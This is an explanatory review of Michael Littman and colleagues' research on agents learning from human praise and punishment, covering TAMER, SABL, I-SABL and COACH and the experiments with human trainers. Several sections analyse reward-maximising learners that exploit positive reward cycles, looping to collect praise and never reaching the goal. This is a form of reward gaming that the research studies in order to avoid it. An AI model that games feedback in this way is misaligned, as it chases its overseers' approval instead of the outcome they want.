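# Michael Littman's research on agents learning from human evaluative feedback

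## The problem of learning from a trainer's praise and punishment

Learning from evaluative feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person (the trainer) teaches a program or robot (the learner) by watching it act and responding with praise, punishment or a score. The trainer writes no code and gives no demonstration, so the learner must infer what the trainer wants from these responses alone. Between 2014 and 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman and various collaborators studied what such responses mean and how a learner should use them.

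The trainer has a target policy in mind, a rule that gives the right action for every situation. After each action the trainer can praise, punish or stay silent. The learner never sees the target policy, and the trainer can only guess at the learner's current policy from its actions. The method is attractive because judging a behavior is often easier than performing it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave the example of a simulated helicopter, where someone who can't fly it can still tell good flying from bad.

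### Who did the work

Littman is a professor of computer science and associate provost for AI at Brown University. He studies machine learning and decision-making under uncertainty. Brown Technology Innovations' profile page *Michael Littman* also lists a recent term as a division director at the US National Science Foundation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a member in 2026, according to Brown CS's *Michael Littman Has Been Elected To The American Academy* (2026).

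The feedback research began among computer scientists at three universities: Robert Loftin and David Roberts at North Carolina State, Bei Peng and Matthew Taylor at Washington State, and James MacGlashan, Jeff Huang and Littman at Brown. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presented two algorithms, SABL and I-SABL, that treat feedback as a form of communication. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes the algorithms at greater length, in a journal volume dated 2016.

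Meanwhile Littman had begun working with psychologists, chiefly Mark Ho and Joseph Austerweil, then both at Brown, and Fiery Cushman at Harvard. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues watched people train virtual dogs. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gave a theoretical argument, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported a much larger set of experiments. Ho and the computer scientists collaborated on *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the algorithm COACH. The last paper in the series, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), came from Brown alone. It analysed COACH and proposed a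 variant, E-COACH.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

All these papers use terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. To illustrate these terms, suppose a dog is on a garden path of four tiles in a row, the last of which lies in front of a house door.

The *state* is the tile the dog stands on. An *action* is a step forward or back, and a step forward from the last tile takes the dog into the house. A *policy* is the dog's rule for picking an action on each tile. It may specify one action or, if the dog is undecided, a probability for each action. The owner's target policy is to step forward on every tile.

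A *reward* is a number that the dog receives after each action. For now, let it be 1 for entering the house and 0 for anything else. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives k steps after the next one is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, the house is worth 1 to a dog about to enter it from the last tile, 0.9 one tile further back, then 0.81, and 0.729 from the first tile.

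These figures are *state values*. The state value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever its policy recommends, and follows the policy from then on. When an action always leads to the same next state s′, the two fit together as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′),

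where R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the learner's current policy achieves on average from the same state. For example, suppose a half-trained dog on the last tile goes in half the time and steps back half the time, and always comes forward again after stepping back. Its state value on that tile is 0.84. Going in has an action value of 1, so its advantage is +0.16; stepping back has an action value of 0.68, so its advantage is −0.16. Once the dog has learned to go in every time, the state value rises to 1 and the advantage of going in falls to 0, although going in is as good an action as before. An advantage therefore depends on both the action and the policy, which matters for COACH because the algorithm treats the trainer's feedback as an estimate of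 the advantage.

### Feedback as a reward to maximise

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function. Here the learner has only the trainer's feedback. The simplest approach is to use that feedback as the reward and run a standard algorithm. Early systems did this, including Cobot, a chat-room agent that was rewarded by many users. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count it among the first of its kind in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The idea also has a long history in psychology, where operant conditioning explains how a rat comes to press a lever for food. As Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2019, if the task is to press one particular lever once, it makes no difference whether the learner treats the food as a reward or as a hint. It does make a difference when the task is a sequence of actions.

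In the path example, the owner could teach in a way that most people would find sensible, giving praise (+0.5) for each step forward and nothing for a step back. Going into the house earns a treat (+1) and ends the episode, so no more feedback follows. These values come from the scale that Ho and colleagues used, on which praise sits halfway between doing nothing and a few delicious treats. The dog maximises discounted feedback with γ = 0.9. From the last tile, it can go in, or it can step back and come forward again, collecting 0 and then 0.5.

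| Plan from the last tile | Discounted feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Go in at once | 1 | 1 |
| One lap back and forth, then go in | 0.45 + 0.81 × 1 | 1.26 |
| Two laps, then go in | 0.45 + 0.81 × 1.26 | 1.47 |
| Step back and forth for ever | 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) | 2.37 |

Every lap adds reward, and the best plan is never to enter the house. The last total, x, is the value of looping forever. Each lap takes two steps and returns the dog to where it started, so x = 0.5γ + γ²x, which gives x = 0.5γ/(1 − γ²). This exceeds 1 whenever γ is greater than about 0.78.

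Even a dog that already followed the target policy would not keep following it under the owner's feedback. Its state value is 1 on the last tile, 1.4 on the tile before, 1.76 on the one before that and 2.08 at the start of the path, because a dog further from the door has more praise ahead of it. On the last tile, stepping back therefore has an advantage of 0.9 × 1.4 − 1, or +0.26. Ho and colleagues made the same point in 2017 about a pigeon that a teacher feeds for approaching a button. Moving away becomes valuable because it lets the pigeon approach again.

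Such a loop is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to its starting state with a net gain in reward. The cycle on the path gains 0.45 per lap. Such a cycle keeps the learner from the goal only if the learner values future reward enough for the laps to outweigh the goal. A dog with γ = 0.5 would gain from each lap but still do better by going in.

At γ = 0.9, the owner could fix the feedback by punishing each step back by a little more than 0.26, or by making the treat worth more than 2.37, which is above the scale's maximum. Withholding praise until the dog is indoors would also work, but the dog would get no feedback along the way. These corrections are small on four tiles. In a larger task, Ho and colleagues argued, the trainer has to foresee the loops and make the effort to punish every action that would complete one. Their experiments suggest that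 people seldom do this.

They also raised the problem of what happens after training ends. A trainer usually wants the behaviour to last, but a learner that walks the path for praise has no reason to keep walking it once the praise stops.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who had worked on the same problem at the University of Texas at Austin, called these loops "positive circuits" in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) and measured how much harm they do in practice. They took models of the feedback that 19 people had given in an earlier study, in which a simulated car has to rock between two hills to climb one of them, and had a learner maximise each model's feedback at different discount factors (γ). The learner performed as badly as possible with 18 of the 19 models at γ = 0.99 and with all 19 at γ = 1. Those people had been training a learner that ignored the future,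 so their feedback may have suited that kind of learner. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 new trainers teach a simulated robot to find its way through a grid, and each trainer's learner used one of five discount factors. Performance again fell as γ rose. With seven to ten people in each group, the difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 and at 1 but not at 0.7. At the two highest discount factors, most trainers gave more punishment than praise, which looks like an attempt to adapt.

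The results also help explain why researchers have tended to use low discount factors for agents that learn from human feedback. Designers of ordinary reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7 and a well-known virtual kitchen agent used 0.75. The garden path's threshold of 0.78 depends on the numbers chosen for that example, but any learner that discounts future rewards heavily has less to gain from repeating a loop.

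Continuing the feedback after the dog enters the house can also remove the incentive to loop, which counts against dismissing the reward reading altogether. The dog gains by looping on the path partly because entering the house ends the feedback. Suppose instead that entering returns the dog to the first tile and the feedback continues. Repeatedly walking the path and entering the house is then worth about 6.45 from the last tile, well above 2.37. Knox and Stone tried this change in the grid and obtained successful learning at γ = 0.99. But when they used learners that could not update their estimates for the whole grid at once, as learners in large tasks generally cannot, people's bias towards praise caused problems again.

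### TAMER and the next piece of feedback

Knox and Stone's earlier method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), removes the loop by having the learner ignore future feedback. They reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads before praising or punishing it, so the learner need not add up the consequences again. It can treat each response as a label on what it has just done and learn to predict those labels.

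At each time step, a TAMER learner collects any feedback that has arrived since the last step. If there is some, the learner compares it with the feedback its model predicted for the action and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It then takes the available action with the highest predicted feedback. When decisions come too fast for a person to respond to each one, the method spreads a response over several recent actions, weighted by how long people take to react. Many tasks need no separate rule for exploration, because punishment lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one.

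On the path, a TAMER dog that has learned the owner's feedback compares +1 for going in with 0 for stepping back, and goes in. On the earlier tiles, it compares +0.5 with 0 and walks forward. It ignores the praise it could earn later by stepping back, because TAMER sets the discount factor, γ, to 0.

The drawback is that the trainer can convey a policy but not a goal. If the owner gives a treat only at the door, a learner with γ = 0.9 can work backwards from the treat to the whole path, and can plan a way round if a fallen branch blocks it. A TAMER dog learns about each tile separately, so it learns what to do on the last tile and nothing about the other three. Knox and Stone conceded in 2014 that this forces the trainer to micromanage.

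TAMER also leaves its model unchanged when no feedback arrives because, Knox and Stone explained, the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied and have left. This is cautious, but it discards evidence whenever a trainer is silent for a reason, and SABL is based on this observation. The method does not account for praise that shrinks because the learner has improved. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards over time, and recommended a model that could follow the change. MacGlashan and colleagues objected that TAMER still assumes feedback for an action does not depend on the learner's current policy.

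Littman and his collaborators compared three interpretations of feedback, which Shah and colleagues presented together as formulas. Feedback may be a reward, f(s, a) = R(s, a), that the learner should maximize over time. It may indicate which action is right, in the simplest case with a 1 if the action matches the target policy and a 0 otherwise. Or it may judge an action relative to the learner's current behavior, f(s, a) = A(s, a), so a trainer would praise a badly behaved dog for the same action that would get a well-behaved dog scolded.

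## Feedback as a message about which action is right

If the dog treats the owner's praise on the garden path only as information about which steps are right, it has no reason to collect praise. Once it has worked out that forward is the right step on every tile, it goes into the house. Praise and punishment are easy to interpret in this way, but the meaning of silence depends on the trainer. A trainer who gives treats and seldom scolds will withhold the treat when the dog makes a mistake, so silence means "wrong", whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds means "right". Loftin and colleagues built SABL around this observation in 2014.

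### How SABL interprets silence

SABL uses a simple model of how a trainer responds to a single action. The trainer first judges whether the action matches the target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises it. If it seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it. Silence can follow a right action in two ways, because the trainer may have recognised it and said nothing, or mistaken it for a wrong one and said nothing. The same goes for a wrong action, so the probabilities of silence are:

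- after a right action, (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−
- after a wrong action, εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

The two silence rates define four training strategies. Balanced trainers usually respond to both right and wrong actions. Reward-focused trainers praise right actions and mostly ignore wrong ones, while punishment-focused trainers do the reverse. Inactive trainers rarely respond.

Suppose a learner has four possible actions in some state and considers each equally likely to be the right one. It tries one and the trainer stays silent. By Bayes' rule, the learner weights each possibility by how probable silence would be if that possibility were true. With ε = 0.05 and a reward-focused trainer, the probability that the action was right becomes

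0.25 × 0.14 / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 0.05.

The same silence has a different effect under each strategy:

| Training strategy | μ+ | μ− | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Probability that the action was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 67% |
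| Inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 25% |

Praise would have raised the probability to 86% and punishment would have cut it to just under 2%, whatever the trainer's strategy. Silence from a reward-focused trainer is therefore almost as strong a sign as punishment that the action is wrong.

SABL keeps a set of these probabilities for every state, updates them after each response or silence, and takes the action that is currently most probable. If the trainer responds several times to one action, only the last response counts, so a trainer who presses the wrong button can correct the mistake. The algorithm also ignores how strong the praise is. It treats each action as either correct or incorrect and estimates only the probability that it is correct. In their longer 2015 paper, Loftin and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that an extra burst of praise or punishment may reflect the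 trainer's frustration, or the learner's overall performance, and have little to do with the action itself.

SABL's weakness is that someone has to set the silence rates in advance. A learner set up for a punishment-focused trainer but paired with a reward-focused one will treat every silence after a mistake as approval. Assuming a balanced trainer is safer, but then the learner gains no information from silence.

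### How I-SABL infers the strategy

I-SABL estimates the silence rates during training. In states where praise and punishment have already made the right action clear, the learner can compare how often silence followed right and wrong actions. It can then apply these rates to states where it is still unsure. The estimates of the target policy and the silence rates depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between them using expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method.

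It starts from a random guess at the target policy. Given that guess and the whole history of feedback, it works out how probable each combination of silence rates is. It then revises the guess by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest score:

α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences.

The counts are for that action in that state. The weight α is positive, and β is negative if silence has mostly followed wrong actions, positive if it has mostly followed right ones, and close to zero if it has followed both about equally. The algorithm repeats these steps until the guess stops changing. If the learner were certain of the reward-focused rates in the table, each silence would count against an action about 60% as much as a punishment.

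Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with simulated trainers in a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The learner had to identify the target policy from 192 candidates, each the best way to reach one of 48 possible goals under one of four rules about obstacles. The learner could therefore use feedback on one square to learn something about all the others. TAMER loses this advantage because it learns about each situation separately.

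With a reward-focused trainer, I-SABL needed 69 steps on average to identify the policy, about as many as a SABL learner that knew the trainer's strategy from the start (65). SABL needed 153 steps if it assumed a balanced trainer, and failed in most runs if it assumed a punishment-focused one. When the trainer was punishment-focused, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses, because each silence after a right action confirmed that action. With a balanced trainer, I-SABL did as well as SABL. The conditions were favourable, however, because the simulated trainers behaved exactly as the model assumes and I-SABL had only three strategies to choose between in this test.

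### What human trainers did

In the studies with people, participants taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran from the centre to one of the four sides. Participants could reward it, punish it or do nothing, and they ended the session when they thought the dog had learned.

In two studies with volunteers, the researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. They counted 125 reward-focused sessions, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. But they had recruited some of the volunteers from a Japanese dog forum and a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused.

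Paid workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk behaved differently from the volunteers. In the three studies that varied the learner's appearance, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and 59 were reward-focused. Whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference. These figures exclude sessions in which the learner got less than half the policy right. That may have removed some reward-focused trainers, since some of the learners ignored silence and would have learned slowly from them. Still, the volunteers' preference for reward alone is clearly not universal.

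People also made mistakes. About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit responses were wrong, compared with 3.4% in one of the paid studies. In about 7% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer also changed strategy, at first only giving rewards and later punishing errors too, perhaps to protect what the dog had already learned. Silence means something different after such a change, but the model treats its meaning as fixed.

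The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that scored praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, much as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

SABL's lead must come from how it handled praise and punishment, because it had been set to assume a balanced trainer and so ignored silence too. The result is therefore not evidence for the value of silence. One likely reason for the lead is that the averaging learners added up every response to an action, so several mistaken presses could take a long time to undo.

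The second volunteer study did test the use of silence, by comparing SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the policy right. I-SABL pulled ahead only after that, as one would expect if it first needs some settled cases to infer the trainer's strategy. About three-quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused trainer, so silence carried a lot of information. I-SABL would have helped much less with the paid workers, who responded to most actions.

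Both comparisons lost many participants. Only 71 of 126 people in the first study and 26 of 43 in the second completed training with at least one learner, and the analysis used only completed sessions. If people gave up more often on some learners than on others, the percentages could be too high or too low. The task was also only one step long, since the dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared. No learner could fall into a positive reward cycle, so the studies can't show how SABL compares with a learner that plans ahead to collect praise.

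### An algorithm that ignores silence

SABL was not the first algorithm to treat feedback as evidence about the right action. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, had the learner count "right" and "wrong" labels. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal, judged on those labels alone, is

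C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

When each state has only one right action, Advise also uses the labels on the other actions, and it gives the same result as a SABL learner that assumes a balanced trainer, with C in place of 1 − ε. Advise makes no assumption about how often a trainer responds, so it learns nothing from silence. It adds a way to combine human feedback with the learner's own experience of reward from its environment, which is to multiply the probabilities that the two sources give to each action. In small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher that labelled every action correctly, this worked better than three methods that first turned the labels into rewards.

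In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) then tested the method with 26 people, who commented on recorded games of Pac-Man. They were silent 30% of the time on average, so an algorithm that ignores silence misses a good deal of their behaviour. Their feedback still helped the learner more than feedback from a simulated teacher, which knew only one way to win and criticised moves that were part of other ways of winning.

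The researchers also asked half the participants to treat silence as approval and the other half to treat it as criticism. On the harder of the two boards, learners averaged 371 points with feedback from the first group, 410 with feedback from the second, and 413 with feedback from people who had received no instruction about silence. So telling people what their silence will mean doesn't necessarily make their feedback more useful.

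### Whether people intend a message

SABL's results show that a learner can benefit from treating feedback as a message, but not whether people intend it as one. In 2015, Ho and colleagues designed a multi-step task to test this, in which trainers should behave differently depending on whether they are sending messages or setting incentives. A trainer who wants to signal which steps are right will praise each of them, even if the praise adds up to a positive reward cycle. A trainer who is designing rewards for a reward-maximising learner should avoid such cycles, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them.

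Ho and colleagues published the full set of experiments in 2019. The experiments used a grid of nine tiles, where the dog had to take four steps along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. In Experiment 1a, 39 people responded to 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to no feedback at all. These judgments let the researchers check for cycles that would be worthwhile by the participant's own standards, without assuming that a scolding exactly cancels out praise.

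By this test, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle. A dog that followed the first three steps of the path and returned through the garden would have gained 1.20 on average, more than the value of the treats at the top of the scale. A follow-up experiment with 80 people gave similar results whether the scale offered only physical consequences, such as a tap or a biscuit, or only words. The cycles therefore don't depend on people thinking of praise as communication and biscuits as incentives.

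One group of 15 people gave the feedback that the message hypothesis predicts, rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any permitted tile, even if it was walking away from the house, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Eleven of these 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of them had apparently understood it. They may have meant to first teach the dog to stay on the path, or assumed that it would sort the tiles into good and bad ones.

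This also matters for SABL, because it treats mistaken praise as an occasional error that further feedback will correct, while these trainers would praise the same wrong move every time.

To see what happens as a dog improves, the researchers had 41 people in Experiment 2b train a dog programmed to get better over four days and then perform perfectly for seven. Praise for the steps along the path shrank steadily but stayed well above zero. The next day, the dog walked the loop through the garden, and its average gain of 0.19 was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

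This supports the message hypothesis less strongly than Experiment 1a does. Shorter loops may still have been rewarded, since a dog could earn praise by stepping back and forth on the path, but the cycle the researchers set out to test had mostly disappeared. The shrinking praise is also a problem for any model in which equally right actions always get the same response.

In Experiment 3a, the learners could respond to the feedback. Each of 180 people trained one of six kinds of learner for ten game days. Four kinds were reward-maximising and two were action-signalling. The reward-maximising learners differed in whether they planned ahead or learned by trial and error, and in how optimistic they were about moves they hadn't tried. Simulations had confirmed that a trainer who used feedback as an incentive could teach all six the whole task.

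Participants taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably went on to enter the house. The others stayed on the path to collect more praise, and participants did not praise them less for it. The learners that planned ahead were the best at exploiting praise, and they received slightly more of it. The results were broadly similar when the learner never made random moves, and when it was a four-year-old boy learning to walk to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

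These experiments are strong evidence that people don't naturally design feedback for a learner that tries to maximise it. They are less conclusive about what people do instead. Ho and colleagues accepted that their two hypotheses don't cover every possible strategy, and that people may mix them. They also pointed out that rewards aren't arbitrary signals. Few people would use a shock to mean "right" and a biscuit to mean "wrong", so the message depends partly on the shock hurting and the biscuit tasting good.

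### Why a learner should treat a teacher differently

In "Social is special" (2017), Ho and colleagues argued that learners should treat a teacher's feedback differently from ordinary reward. A reward such as honey is valuable in itself, and an animal has to learn by experience which actions lead to it. A teacher may already know which actions those are, so the learner can avoid much trial and error by treating praise as information about an action's long-term value.

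One advantage is that the lesson can last after the teacher leaves. A girl who takes her father's praise for sharing her toys as a sign that sharing is worthwhile has a reason to keep sharing when he is out of the room. A second advantage is that the learner can draw conclusions about actions the teacher has not commented on. A toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair can infer that the next steps, getting onto the counter and playing with the shiny knife, are also bad ideas.

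The paper also holds that an absence of feedback is not a signal and should not change the learner's estimate of an action's value. SABL does learn from silence, but it and the paper mostly address different situations. SABL assumes that the trainer is watching and could have responded. Once the trainer has left, silence is certain after both right and wrong actions (μ+ = μ− = 1), and with these values SABL's formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. The learner needs to detect that the trainer has gone, however. If a reward-focused trainer left and the learner kept updating as before, it would treat each new silence as evidence against actions it had learned correctly.

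The argument concerns how learners ought to treat feedback. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence that people do treat it this way was circumstantial, with much of it coming from studies of how children imitate adults. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) later reported experiments on punishment itself. People expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to work as well as a harmful one, and expected learning to depend on how easily the recipient could work out what the punishment meant.

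## Feedback that depends on how the learner currently behaves

TAMER and SABL both assume that a trainer's response depends on the action and the situation, but not on how well the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in 2017. Trainers in earlier studies had praised less as the learner improved, but they might have been tired. The evidence would be stronger if the same step earned praise from trainers who had seen the learner do worse and punishment from those who hadn't.

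### The policy-dependence experiment

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A bad dog walked straight across the green, a passable dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The workers saw examples of all three and learned which kind of dog they had. They then scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with punishments below zero, "do nothing" at zero, and praise and treats above it.

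The dog walked to the goal three times, following a fixed script whatever the feedback. On the first two walks it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. On the third, every dog behaved passably, so all participants saw the same first step. They scored it as follows:

| First two walks | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
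| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. In this task, the same action could therefore receive praise or punishment depending on the learner's earlier behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues gave no sample size in either the conference paper or the preprint. The spread of the scores and the test results fit about 20 people per group, but this is a rough estimate. Participants also disagreed with one another. In the first group, the mean is so far below the median that some of them must have punished the dog even though it had improved.

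People may judge this way even when they aren't teaching. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday’s Reward is Today’s Punishment*, recruited 900 workers to rate recordings of programs playing Atari video games. In all three games, people rated a middling player higher after watching a weak one and lower after watching a strong one. The researchers attributed this to a contrast effect, a bias psychologists have also found in sports judging and speed dating. A teacher who rewards improvement would respond to how the dog usually behaves, whereas a contrast effect depends on what the person has just seen. The dog experiment can't separate these explanations, because the dog's recent behaviour was also its usual behaviour.

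Ramesh and colleagues also simulated trainers whose feedback shrank as the learner improved. In the game Breakout, the learner's average score fell from 24.2 to 0.3 when feedback shrank exponentially with every new high score, although some milder forms of shrinkage did no harm. This learner used the feedback as its reward, so the result is a reason not to treat policy-dependent feedback as reward, but it doesn't show that such feedback is useless to learners that use it differently.

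### The advantage as a model of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures an action against what the learner's current policy achieves on average. They chose it because it reproduces three patterns that behaviour analysts recommend to trainers:

- *Diminishing returns*: the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it.
- *Differential feedback*: the trainer responds more strongly to larger improvements or deteriorations.
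- *Policy shaping*: the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm of the same name is unrelated.

Suppose a learner can choose between three actions with values of 0, 5 and 10, and already behaves correctly everywhere else, so these values stay fixed. If it picks the worst action 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its state value is 0.15. The middle action then has an advantage of 5 − 0.15, or +4.85. As the learner's habits change, so do the advantages:

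| Learner's current policy | State value | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action 98% of the time | 0.15 | −0.15 | +4.85 | +9.85 |
| Each action equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best action 98% of the time | 9.85 | −9.85 | −4.85 | +0.15 |

Trainers praise the best action less as the learner adopts it, and they switch from praising a mediocre action to punishing it. Fading praise lets a trainer step back without declaring that training is over, and large responses draw attention to the behaviour that matters most. Praising a mediocre action gives the learner a direction to follow before it has found the best one.

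The formula only partly fits the dog experiment. It predicts a score of about zero when a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, but participants gave that dog −18.3. The formula also predicts a lower score for the dog that used to take the shortest route, but that dog's mean score was slightly higher. Participants had seen the shortest route before training began, so they may have compared the dog's choice with that route as well as with its earlier choices.

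The model also implies that a perfect learner should never receive praise, because no action can improve on what it already does. But Ho and colleagues' trainers kept praising a dog that had stopped making mistakes. Feedback clearly can depend on the learner's policy, but these experiments don't confirm that people calculate anything like an exact advantage.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, did not rely on an exact formula. Using scores that 50 people had given to learners in three computer games, they found that similar behaviour often received very different scores. They attributed this to shifting expectations, though their plots don't clearly separate these from random inconsistency. Their method compares scores that one person gave within the same five seconds and fits a reward function that predicts which behaviour scored higher. If the person's standard stays roughly the same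 in that time, it affects both scores equally and doesn't change which is higher.

### How COACH uses feedback

COACH is based on a family of reinforcement learning algorithms called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates state values. After each action, the critic calculates

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. If the critic's estimates are accurate, this number equals the advantage on average. The actor then makes the action more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative.

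COACH removes the critic and puts the trainer's feedback, f, in its place:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy, Δθ is the change in them, and α is the learning rate. The term π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to increase that probability. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner taking more probable actions more often, which gives them more chances to be reinforced.

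Suppose the policy has one preference number for each of three equally probable actions. Feedback of +1 raises the preference for the chosen action by 0.67α and lowers each of the others by 0.33α. Feedback of −1 does the reverse. Silence doesn't change the preferences, so COACH doesn't use the information that SABL extracts from it.

The algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback for an action equals

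Q(s, a) − v(s),

where v(s) can be any amount that depends on the state but not on the action. The advantage meets this condition, with v(s) equal to the state value. The choice of v(s) doesn't matter because adding the same amount to the feedback for every action pushes all their probabilities up together. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes cancel out on average.

A consistently harsh trainer can therefore still teach COACH. The −18.3 for the passable dog need not be a problem if the same people would have given correspondingly higher scores to better steps and lower scores to worse ones. We can't know from the experiment whether they would have, because it compared scores for only one step.

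This condition is still hard to meet, because a trainer would need to see the learner's policy to give exact advantages, and a real trainer has to estimate it from the learner's actions. The proof also assumes that updates weight each state correctly, which COACH's updates do not.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, in a simulated grid. When the simulated trainer gave exact advantages, COACH learned best, while 29% of TAMER runs never improved in 100 episodes. The test wasn't entirely fair to TAMER, because the published update rule for the simplified version adds up feedback instead of correcting a prediction. When the trainer rewarded each right action, COACH and TAMER both did well, but Q-learning fell into positive reward cycles and avoided the goal.

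COACH did poorly when feedback consisted only of the task's own rewards and penalties, with the main reward at the goal. This version of COACH applied feedback only to the most recent action, so the reward at the goal couldn't reinforce the steps that led there. When feedback also affected earlier actions, COACH did reasonably well, although Q-learning was still faster.

### Real-time COACH and the TurtleBot study

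The same adjustment is necessary on a robot, because people can't respond to each action immediately. The TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond. By the time feedback arrives, the robot may have chosen 6 to 24 more actions.

Real-time COACH assigns feedback to the action taken six steps earlier and to those before it, using an *eligibility trace*. This is a running total of past decisions in which the weight of each decision shrinks by a factor λ at every step. The learner updates the trace, e, and then the policy:

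e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give +1, −1 or +4, and several quick presses added up. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so a decision lost half its weight in just under half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999 and losing half the weight took almost four minutes, so a single +4 press could reinforce nearly everything the robot had done since training began.

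The robot used a camera to detect a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. It learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes including the time spent checking them:

- follow the ball
- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- go to the cylinder

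For the last behaviour, the trainer used lure training, a technique borrowed from animal trainers. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the other two. It could not reinforce a long enough stretch of behaviour for lure training to work. When it had to alternate between the objects, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder.

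The researchers reproduced this forgetting in a simpler task. The TAMER robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward when only the cylinder was. The trainer first rewarded staying with many quick presses, then taught the robot to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer then gave it a single, milder reward, and it moved forward.

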